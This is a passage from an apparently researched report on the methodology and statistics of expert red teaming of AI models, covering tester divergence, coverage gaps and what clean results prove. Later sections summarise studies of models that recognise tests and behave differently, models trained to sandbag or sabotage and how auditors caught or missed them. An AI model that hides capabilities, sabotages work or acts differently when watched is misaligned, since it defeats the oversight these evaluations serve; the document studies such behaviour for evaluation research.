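For AI red teaming, these studies imply that two experts could read the same transcript and record different findings. If the poll worker read the lawyer's transcript, he might accept the outdated deadline as correct. The size of the effect may not carry over, because a usability problem is vaguer than a wrong date. On the other hand, the evaluators watched the same recording, while red teamers don't share one. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues write in *Is What You See What You Get?* that evaluators are more likely to uncover different issues when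 a study imposes fewer controls on them. A campaign in which each expert holds her own conversations imposes very few.

Results vary even without people in the process. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same automated bug-hunting tool with the same model shared between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws that either run found.

### Does reacting to the model make sessions diverge more?

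The poll worker and the lawyer diverged because each reacted to a different reply. But one experiment suggests that results can vary even more when the tester ignores the replies.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in mental-health conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated patients. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played 50 fixed characters, each with a life history and a condition such as panic disorder. It also judged the replies and stopped a conversation at the first breach, such as a promise that the patient would definitely be fine or an offer to act as a private therapist. In the scripted version, the patient followed a planned escalation whatever the model replied. In the adaptive version, a planner read each reply and aimed the next message at any sign of weakening.

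The two versions produced breaches about equally often, in 87.3% of scripted conversations and 88% of adaptive ones. But the adaptive patients produced them much sooner, at turn 4.64 on average instead of turn 9.21. This is a large gain for an expert with a limited number of turns, because an eight-turn thread would end before the average scripted breach.

The adaptive patients also tended to push each character's conversations towards one dominant kind of failure, while the scripted ones produced more variety. For characters with substance-use problems, the model encouraged the patient to depend on it in every adaptive breach. An adaptive tester keeps returning to a weakness once it appears, so two testers who react to the same weakness may reach the same failure through different conversations. This narrowing occurred within individual characters but not across all of them, where the most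 common failure, false reassurance, made up a slightly smaller share of the adaptive breaches (48.5%) than of the scripted ones (56.5%).

The three models' breach rates ranged from 78% to 98% in the scripted version but converged on about 88% in the adaptive version. With breaches this common, the experiment could hardly have shown that one version finds faults the other misses. It also used only one simulated adversary, GPT-5.2, which had consistent habits. Ten human experts would have different habits, and their sessions might well have varied more.

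### When divergence is useful

If all ten security professionals had followed the same path as the best one, the university would have learned of 13 vulnerabilities instead of 49. Divergence between sessions therefore helps a developer discover more problems, provided the developer can pay for enough sessions and records all of them.

The record has to include the sessions in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI's usual write-ups omit them, so the sample size *n* is unknown and nobody can compute the Good–Turing estimate. With a complete log, the next tester could also see that nobody had yet tried the Ohio question in Spanish, and start there. Another team could rerun the logged prompts, although rerunning them raises other difficulties.

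If managers give every tester a separate topic, they avoid duplicated work but lose the overlap that the Lincoln–Petersen method needs to estimate how many problems were missed. As a compromise, they could have a second tester explore some of the same seeds, without the two comparing notes until both have finished. If the second testers used a tenth of the 800 threads, at most 80 threads would be unavailable for new seeds. The resulting estimate would be rough and probably too low, but still useful, because a developer with only a list of 18 problems can't tell whether 12 or 500 others remain.

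## Which risks are left untested?

Experts pick subjects they know, write in languages they speak and imagine users like those they have met, so the gaps in a campaign are not random. A second campaign would fill many of the gaps if they were, but a second team with the same background and instructions will tend to leave the same ones. For example, a developer could run five campaigns on election administration with such teams without learning how its model treats a voter who writes in Somali.

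### Who does the testing

In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts had introduced bias. The experts tended to have higher education or industry experience, and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding researchers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

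Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed an even narrower group, 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. The researchers found them through public datasets and papers, and only three worked in industry, so they may be quite unlike the experts a developer hires. They acknowledged limits to what they could judge. One said that only a professional could assess whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Another, who was working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law there differed from the law at home.

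Even experts in the right subject, such as a chemist hired to check the poison gas, have blind spots. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed in China was working on an AI system for psychological therapy. Psychologists had advised on it, and he saw nothing wrong with their questionnaires, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the questions, and they lost patience with long ones. A psychologist who tested the system by reading its questions could approve them all and miss the problem. Similarly, an election lawyer may accept a correct answer about provisional ballots that a first-time voter can't follow.

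### What the instructions name

Most campaigns tell testers what to look for. In a 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues sorted works on manual red teaming by target. Twenty-one named specific categories of harm, and five left the target open.

Instructions to red teamers can exclude many risks. Meta asked crowdworkers to get a chatbot to produce hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, and to ignore factual errors when they marked its replies. This made sense for a study of offensive language, but a worker who received a wrong registration deadline would have marked the reply as acceptable. Anthropic told its crowdworkers not to raise several topics in one conversation, so nobody would ask about the provisional ballot of a voter who has just moved to another county.

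The same researchers tested how much the wording of instructions matters. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three risk domains (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of specificity, which produced 45 instruction sets. The least specific version named only the domain, the middle one named a subdomain such as loss of life, and the most specific one added a single concrete harm.

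An AI attacker then wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. After the researchers removed failed responses, 20,812 remained. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named as a domain / a subdomain / one concrete harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
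| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Averaging across domains hides opposite effects of specificity. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7%, compared with 20.7% for the least specific and 16.0% for the middle level. For the other two domains, success fell as instructions became more specific, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with a more specific aim. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals, while a vaguer aim lets the attacker find something less well guarded.

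Most of these differences are modest. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change of risk domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The choice of risk domain therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of target model.

The apparent effects of examples and definitions are less certain, because the researchers assigned only the domain and the level of specificity. Whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five organisations had written the original. The Anthropic and UK texts contained examples, and the Meta and UK texts contained definitions. If each organisation's text accounted for about a fifth of the attacks, these averages imply that the Anthropic text succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than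 the Meta text. That gap contributes to both results, but something other than examples or definitions may have caused it. For example, the Anthropic text encouraged testers to be creative, while the Meta text limited them to 30 words per message. The effect of length is hard to isolate for a similar reason, since the KAIST original was by far the shortest and the UK original by far the longest.

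The bigger limitation for manual red teaming is that all the attackers were AI agents. A repeat with an unnamed commercial model, first as attacker and then as target, produced the same main patterns, but it also involved no people. Psychologists first described framing effects in humans, so experts are probably susceptible too. But Feffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that expertise affects how people interpret and question the framing of a task. An election lawyer told to look for partisan slant would still notice a wrong deadline. The effect of wording on experts may therefore differ in size, and sometimes even in direction.

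The experiment also measured how often attackers elicited the harm they were told to look for, but not which other harms they neglected. The interviews by Ren and colleagues are more useful for identifying neglected harms, though less precise. One expert described testing a Chinese government chatbot with a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. The team wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce the restricted terms. Working through such a list can take months, but the team could finish it without checking whether the chatbot gives users a wrong registration deadline, because that error contains no restricted term.

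### Easy findings and unwelcome ones

Testers also neglect risks when other findings are easier to get. The crowdworkers described earlier, for example, kept returning to the area where harmful replies came easily. Feffer and colleagues warned in their 2024 review that risks which take more work to expose may then remain completely untested. An expert with three days and a form to fill in has some of the same incentives.

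Having many examples can hide repetition. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, contained more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of the sentences reworded the same action. Another said people could at best try to cover as much as possible, because new risks and new ways to exploit a model would always appear.

Managers can also discourage testers from looking in certain places. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before a public release. By then, a fault in the basic design is expensive to fix and can delay the launch. One tester recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders (the "blue team") win. Another team found a serious flaw in a weather-prediction system, and its leaders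 angrily ordered it to stop the attacks. After such experiences, testers will presumably look for smaller problems next time.

Managers can also steer testers away from old faults. One manager told testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. This may produce more original findings, but the team then has to trust that the engineers fixed the old faults. Working closely with the developers can also narrow what testers look for. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for faults suggested by its training and become less creative.

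These accounts come from 17 people in China whom the researchers recruited through social networks and personal referrals. More than half had less than a year's experience. Their accounts can't show how common such pressure is, in China or elsewhere. An outside expert also has less to fear from a developer's managers than an employee does, although she may want to be invited back.

### Which user, and how long a conversation?

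When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One mentioned people who easily believe others, another mentioned teenagers, and a third named only the customers of her company's shopping platform. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues likewise found that practitioners often did not address "risk for whom" and assessed harm to a generic population, without considering groups such as young people or older adults.

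If nobody specifies what kind of user to write as, the tester will probably write as herself. An election lawyer would then ask grammatical questions as an educated adult who already knows that provisional ballots exist. A voter who doesn't know the term has to describe her situation in other words, and the model may answer her differently.

Testing in one language can also miss faults that appear in another. One practitioner asked a model in English and in Chinese whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The English reply warned that it would inevitably ruin his vision and added a sarcastic remark about going blind early. The Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged him to keep using the phone. Another practitioner pointed out that a model can work in several languages without adapting to their cultures. A reply such as "that's a good question" is ordinary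 in English but sounds strange in Korean.

The other common assumption is that a conversation consists of one prompt and one reply. Of the 22 practitioners, 19 worked on such single exchanges and only three developed methods for conversations of several turns, even though interviewees thought that longer conversations could expose failures that a single prompt would miss. These practitioners build datasets, and single prompts are easier to store and reuse. Experts who test a model by hand naturally hold longer conversations, but a developer who turns their findings into an automated test may keep only the prompt that produced the bad reply and lose the conversation before it.

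### Counting the empty cells

A simple table can show gaps in testing that are hard to see in a list of findings. Suppose the ten experts have 800 threads for election administration in Ohio. The developer is worried about five harms: wrong registration rules, wrong identification rules, wrong deadlines, partisan slant and discouragement from voting. It also wants to cover four languages and four types of voter. That makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 cells, so each cell could receive ten threads.

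When the experts choose what to test, they write 90% of their threads in English and the rest in Spanish. They play a settled voter with a permanent address in three-quarters of all threads and a first-time voter in the others. They divide their effort evenly among the five harms, so each number below covers five cells, one per harm.

| Language | Settled voter | First-time voter | Voter without a fixed address | Voter who needs help at the polls |
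|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 540 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanish | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Somali | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experts have tested 20 of the 80 cells in the matrix. If the model makes a mistake in 5% of their threads, they will still report 40 findings, probably covering every harm on the list. An engineer who reads those findings will think the campaign was productive and have no reason to suspect that three-quarters of the matrix was left untested.

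Some of the 20 visited cells also contain very few threads. Each harm has 108 threads with a settled English-speaking voter but only four with a first-time voter who writes in Spanish. A fault that appears in one thread in ten is almost certain to turn up in 108 threads, but has only about a 34% chance of turning up in four. Counting a cell as covered after one visit would therefore overstate coverage.

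The matrix can understate a campaign's coverage because the cells aren't independent. A model that has learned an outdated deadline will probably give it in all four languages, so testers can infer something about the Somali cells from the English threads. The two answers about eyesight show that it is hard to know in advance how much they can infer. The matrix can also overstate coverage, since every cell contains thousands of possible threads. If the developer distinguished short, medium and long conversations, the matrix would have 240 cells, with only about three threads for each.

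### What would it cost to fill them?

Before testing begins, the developer could assign three threads to each of the 80 cells, which would take 240 of the 800 threads. This could expose a gross failure in a neglected group. If the model gave wrong answers in half of the threads in a cell, three threads would include at least one wrong answer 87.5% of the time. A subtler fault that appears in one thread out of ten would show up only about 27% of the time.

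They also leave only 560 of the 800 threads for everything else. If the experts had planned to spend all 800 on one seed, their chance of finding a fault that appears once in a thousand threads would fall from about 55% to 43%. That loss matters more when testing for help with a weapon than when testing voting information.

The Somali cells need 60 of the assigned threads, which would take one expert 30 hours at half an hour each. That is a manageable amount of time, but the developer has to find somebody who speaks Somali and knows Ohio's election rules. If it pairs a Somali speaker with an election lawyer instead, the total doubles to 60 person-hours. The lawyer could work alone with translation software, but she would then be judging the translation and might not notice that the original was rude or confusing.

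In late 2024, Singapore's government recruited experts from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias in English and their own languages. Recruiting by region can fill one gap in coverage, but the exercise's scoring rules could open another. According to Feffer and colleagues, entries that took more than a set number of turns received no points. This helps organisers compare entries fairly, but it gives participants a reason to abandon any conversation in which a fault might appear late.

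For some types of user, experience matters more than a professional qualification. The KAIST exercise recruited people with lived experience of stereotyping in Korea and paid them $38 each for a session lasting under an hour. A developer could similarly ask people without a fixed address to question the model about voter registration, and have an election lawyer check the answers afterwards. Both are needed because the lawyer might not think of the questions and the voters might not recognise a wrong answer.

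Assigned cells have the same weakness as keyword lists, because nobody is responsible for a harm that the planners left out. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues fixed 22 categories before testing, which makes gaps in the plan easy to see but can overlook harms that nobody expected. Another collected real conversations first and then sorted the risks into six types. This can pick up unexpected harms, but the categories then depend on one researcher's interpretation.

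A campaign can combine the two by reserving time for experts to explore freely. In the example, the 560 unassigned threads could be used for this. Experts would probably spend many of them on settled voters who write in English, but by then somebody would have looked at the other cells. If the experts also recorded the harm, language and user type for each thread, the developer could see how they had used the free time and assign different cells in the next campaign.

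### When should coverage be uneven?

Equal coverage is a poor goal in itself. Testing whether a model gives usable instructions for a poison gas deserves more hours than checking for awkward phrasing in Korean, and a developer that gave both equal time would waste its chemists' expertise on minor problems.

The best way to divide testing time depends on how rare the faults are. Suppose the developer moves ten threads from a cell that has 108 to one that has none. If a fault appears in one thread out of ten, the chance of detecting it in the first cell stays above 99.99%, while in the second it rises from zero to about 65%. The move would be worthwhile even if the harm in the first cell were a thousand times worse.

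For a fault that appears in one thread out of a thousand, moving threads from the full cell to the empty one lowers the chance of detection from 10.2% to 9.3% in the full cell and raises it from zero to 1.0% in the empty one. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the choice depends on how severe the harms are. If the full cell concerns a weapon and the empty one a minor rudeness, the threads should stay where they are. Concentrating expert time heavily is therefore easiest to defend for rare, severe harms and hardest for everyday mistakes that the team has already had a hundred chances to see.

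This argument supports uneven coverage only when someone chose it for a reason, not when a team tested mostly in English because everyone on it spoke English. The question bank that Feffer and colleagues published in 2024 includes questions about why developers prioritized one vulnerability over others and what blind spots the team's make-up may cause. If a developer writes down its answers before testing starts, outsiders can later tell which gaps it left on purpose.

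People may disagree about which risks to test. One dataset builder told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he had concentrated on illegal suggestions because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Many people would agree with him, but an actor whose career had suffered from an invented story might not. If a developer lets only its usual experts rank the harms, the ranking will reproduce their blind spots.

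## What does a campaign that finds nothing show?

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that failing to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. They cite earlier work showing that bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. The warning is sound, but under simple assumptions one can still calculate how much a campaign with no findings lowers the probability of a fault.

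Suppose an expert spends her week's 80 threads on the Ohio question and every answer is correct. The developer has two possibilities in mind. The model may give a wrong answer in 1% of threads, which would be too risky, or in 0.5%, which would be acceptable. Call these elicitation rates *q*₁ and *q*₀. If the threads are independent, the riskier model produces *n* clean threads in a row with probability (1 − *q*₁)ⁿ, and the safer model does so with probability (1 − *q*₀)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio* of the null result:

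[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

The riskier model would produce 80 clean threads about 45% of the time and the safer one about 67% of the time, so the ratio is about 0.67. By Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. If it thought the two models equally likely, a week of expert work lowers the probability that it has the riskier one only from 50% to about 40%.

If all ten experts had tested the same question, 800 clean threads would bring the probability below 2%. But even the safer model would produce 800 clean threads only about 2% of the time, so the developer should suspect that the true rate is lower than both of its guesses.

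### How high could the rate still be?

The developer can also calculate an upper bound, which doesn't require it to guess two rates in advance. It looks for the rate *p* at which 80 clean threads would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3.7%.

At any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the true rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, which here is 3.75%. The chance that the true rate is below 3.7% also depends on what the developer knew beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

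A model that misled 3.7% of voters would give 3,700 wrong answers in 100,000 conversations. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, the expert would need about 3,000 threads with no failures, which would take more than 37 weeks.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to use a small test to forecast rare behaviours across a much larger set of queries. Its method takes the probability that each test prompt will draw out a behaviour and extrapolates from the highest ones. For example, it uses 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probabilities among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts. An expert at a chat window also can't see these probabilities, so when the model answers correctly, she can't tell how close it came to giving a wrong answer.

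But she can notice whether the model is still doing new things. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, applies the Good–Turing estimate to tests that have exposed no errors. The estimated chance that the next test will show a new kind of behaviour is also an upper limit on the estimated chance that it will expose an error, since an error would be a new kind of behaviour. If 20 of the expert's 80 correct answers were of a kind she saw only once, the estimated chance that the next thread will show something new is 25%, so she would have good reason to continue even though she has found nothing wrong.

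### What a clean result can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the likelihood ratio to determine which claims a clean test supports. The paper is a single-author preprint from the research group at the security company APIsec, and Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary. It mainly concerns benchmarks, but the formulas also apply to expert threads if the threads are independent.

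Suppose a developer can afford *N* tests and wants a clean result to multiply the odds of elevated risk by τ or less. If the safer model's rate is a fraction *r* of the riskier model's, this is possible only when the riskier model's rate is above roughly

−ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

For 100,000 tests, with *r* and τ both equal to one half, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, finding nothing can't halve the odds. The boundary is about 1.7% for an expert's 80 threads and about 0.17% for the team's 800.

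Kaur also calculated how many clean tests a developer needs at different rates, again assuming that the safer model has half the riskier model's rate. At 80 threads a week, they would take an expert the following amounts of time:

| Riskier model's rate | Clean tests to halve the odds | Expert-weeks | Clean tests to cut the odds tenfold | Expert-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 2 | 458 | 6 |
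| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 17 | 4,602 | 58 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 173 | 46,049 | 576 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 1,733 | 460,514 | 5,756 |

The odds at which a developer should release a model depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should wait until the odds of elevated risk are below 1 to 100. Getting there from even odds takes 915 clean tests if the riskier rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

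Kaur also argues that clean results are informative. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the riskier rate is 1%, a run through all of them that finds no failures cuts the odds of that rate, relative to the safer one, almost fourteenfold. A model could plausibly give wrong voting information that often. It may give usable help with a weapon far less often, although Kaur notes that the real frequency is largely unmeasured.

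### Campaigns that can tell models apart

A skilled campaign could provide much stronger evidence than these figures suggest. Kaur imagines one that finds harm in 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, and counts the whole campaign as a single trial. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which lowers the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 10%. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. If the riskier model failed on one prompt in a thousand and the safer model on one in two thousand, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

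Now suppose the campaign finds harm in 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones. A null result is then two thirds as likely for a risky model as for an acceptable one (0.1/0.15), so it is no stronger evidence than the expert's 80 clean threads. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, a null result provides no evidence about which kind was tested. A team that writes up every vaguely worded answer about provisional ballots could easily end up in this position, because it would find something in almost any model.

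Kaur says the rates in these examples are illustrative and are not estimates for any published procedure. The examples show why a developer can't defend a null result just by saying that its experts usually succeed. The developer also has to know how often they "succeed" against a model that is good enough to release.

### Are 80 threads really 80 trials?

The 80-thread calculation assumes independent threads, but an expert chooses each one based on the others. Kaur says that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and that counting them as a hundred is the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favour. With a single clean trial, the 95% upper bound on the elicitation rate is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

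Counting the expert's whole week as one trial seems too strict if she starts a new conversation for every thread, because the model starts afresh each time, although she still brings the same habits and assumptions. Survey statisticians handle such cases with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation among her 80 threads is 0.1, the design effect is 8.9, so they provide about as much information as nine independent threads. Ten experts' 800 threads would be equivalent to about 90 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, and nobody appears to have published the correlation for expert red teaming.

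*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generated 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that rewriting could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. As an extreme case, suppose that one wording in a hundred always leads to a wrong answer and the others never do. An expert who tries 80 wordings picked at random has a 45% chance of seeing no wrong answers, compared with 99% if she picks one wording at random and repeats it 80 times.

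But dependence can also make a null result stronger. The four-turn tree from the earlier example has 81 threads. If exactly one of them always leads to a wrong answer, an expert who tries 80 threads at random has a 63% chance of finding it, because many will be repeats. If she keeps a list and never repeats a thread, her chance rises to 99%.

Outsiders usually can't tell which of these situations applies. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from frontier developers and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of tests. None of the disclosures included enough information to judge how far the tests depended on one another. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, for example, reported four bad cases among 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 replies, but the card didn't include the number of bad replies.

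### Better search, but different users

Experts search better than chance, so a campaign in which they find nothing should be stronger evidence of safety than one by people typing at random. Suppose the election lawyer's skill raises the share of threads that expose a fault from 1% to 10% for the riskier model and from 0.5% to 5% for the safer one. Eighty threads without a fault would then lower the probability that the model is the riskier one from 50% to just over 1%. This is the best argument for trusting a null result from experts, but it assumes a tenfold improvement that would need to be measured.

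Even then, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate only for threads like those the experts ran. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result places no limit on harm after release. With the coverage shown in the earlier table, the model could mislead every voter who writes in Somali and still pass all 800 threads.

An expert can also get a null result by failing to notice a wrong answer. If she spots only half of them, the effective rates fall to 0.5% and 0.25%, and the probability of the riskier model falls to 45% instead of 40%. Li and colleagues extended their statistical method to imperfect judges, such as an AI model that labels failures cheaply. The extension reduces the number of labels someone has to verify, but some still need checking. For an expert campaign, a second election lawyer could reread a random sample of the threads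 that the first judged acceptable.

### If the model recognises the test

All of these calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way with a tester as with a user. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This may bias results in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it detects a test, or behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

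*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected it was being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts. If the riskier model in the Ohio example hid its fault in 9% of threads, the probability of elevated risk after 80 clean threads would be only slightly higher, at about 42% instead of 40%. If it hid its fault in 90% of threads and the safer model behaved normally, the riskier model would be more likely to pass than the safer one. The same clean result should then raise the probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 58%.

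Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another experiment it cites, on open-weight reasoning models, similar changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. A model may recognise a test without saying so, in which case the 9% is too low.

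*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This may refer to Apollo Research's decision on Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier. If an expert asks about voter identification as an ordinary voter would, her questions are probably harder to recognise as a test than an elaborate simulation, but she loses some of that advantage once she starts writing adversarial prompts.

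### How often do experts find a flaw that is there?

Researchers can measure how often people find a flaw by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know about it to investigate. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, and *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also used auditing tools, so their success rate may not apply to experts who only talk to a model.

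Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and gave the three benign models odd habits as distractions. Another team had to identify the sandbaggers. An easier trial game with five different models came first.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. An automated agent talked with the models, and then a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits examined the agent's reports and transcripts.

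| Exercise | Investigators | Methods | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | 3–4 people | Reading transcripts, prompting | 40 person-hours | Missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Taylor and colleagues, main game, phase one | 3–4 people | The same, plus measurements inside the model | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, main game, phase two | 3–4 people | Further training of the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
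| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher and an automated agent | Reviewing about 2,100 automated transcripts | 2 hours | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |

Phase one of the sandbagging game allowed 32 person-hours per model, not much less than the lawyer's week on the Ohio question. The investigators wrongly flagged all three benign models, and the only model they cleared was a sandbagger with a planted flaw. They put the chance that it was sandbagging at only 25% and called it "the only model that should be deployed," according to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary on the Alignment Forum.

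This result is alarming, but it shouldn't be read as a typical detection rate. The other team had trained the models specifically to fool the investigators, and a fault that arises by accident may be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues say ten models and one investigating team are too few for a quantitative estimate.

The saboteurs in Anthropic's exercise were much easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide, but the automated agent alone found only one of the three. The researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour, some of which contained plain statements of the model's intent to sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that subtle sabotage, which looks like honest mistakes, would be much harder to detect. The exercise is good evidence that human judgement adds something to an automated audit. However, the exercise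 doesn't measure how well experts find faults by hand, because the researcher didn't write the prompts.

Other designs make the investigators' job easier in different ways. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), investigators compared a safe model with a flawed one and received hints about the unwanted behaviour. Experts in a real campaign don't know whether the model has a fault, and nobody can give them hints about one that the developer hasn't found.

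### Measuring the missing rate

Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability, on which a developer can measure how often its testers succeed. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost none report their testers' success rate.

For the Ohio campaign, a developer could train 20 models to give a wrong deadline under various conditions and assign one expert to each for a week. If 18 experts found the fault, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. If the developer also knew that experts report a fault in 10% of acceptable models, then an expert reporting no fault after a week with the real model would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to between about 1% and 26%. That range is still wide, and the exercise would take 20 expert-weeks, twice as many as the original ten-person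 campaign. The developer would also need further tests to establish the 10% rate for acceptable models.

Repeating the exercise is also hard. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that human auditors vary in skill, are hard to recruit in sufficient numbers, and can't investigate the same planted flaw again once they know the answer. The developer would therefore need new flaws or new experts each time.

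The planted flaws would also have to resemble real ones. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues it is unclear how success in such games transfers to real models. This worry is strongest for a model that might strategically hide its aims, because nobody knows what a realistic example would look like. It is weaker for a model that gives wrong voting information, because developers have already seen models make such mistakes and could plant similar ones.

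## Can another team reproduce a finding?

Suppose a second team wants to check the election lawyer's transcript, in which the model gave an outdated deadline. The team could send the model the same prompts and see whether the reply is the same. It could follow her method and see whether the problem comes up again. Or it could ask another election lawyer whether the answer is wrong. A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, the model may never repeat the wrong deadline, even though every election lawyer who reads the transcript agrees that it was wrong.

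### Does the same prompt give the same reply?

Sending a model the same prompt again often doesn't produce the same response, because the software draws each token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models, repeating each request 20 times at temperatures from zero to one. An AI judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels on different runs. One request for harmful instructions produced three refusals, nine partial answers and eight cases of full compliance. A tester who got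 full compliance would have reported a serious failure, while a second tester who got a refusal might have thought the first was mistaken.

Replies were least consistent where the rules are unclear. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests varied that much. The models were much smaller than the ones experts usually test, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

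Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the requests changed label between runs. The judge caused some of these changes by labelling inconsistently. Others probably came from rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order in which they add them can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

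The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is now an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, although the fix slows the server down. An expert who uses a commercial chat product can't apply the fix, because the developer runs the server.

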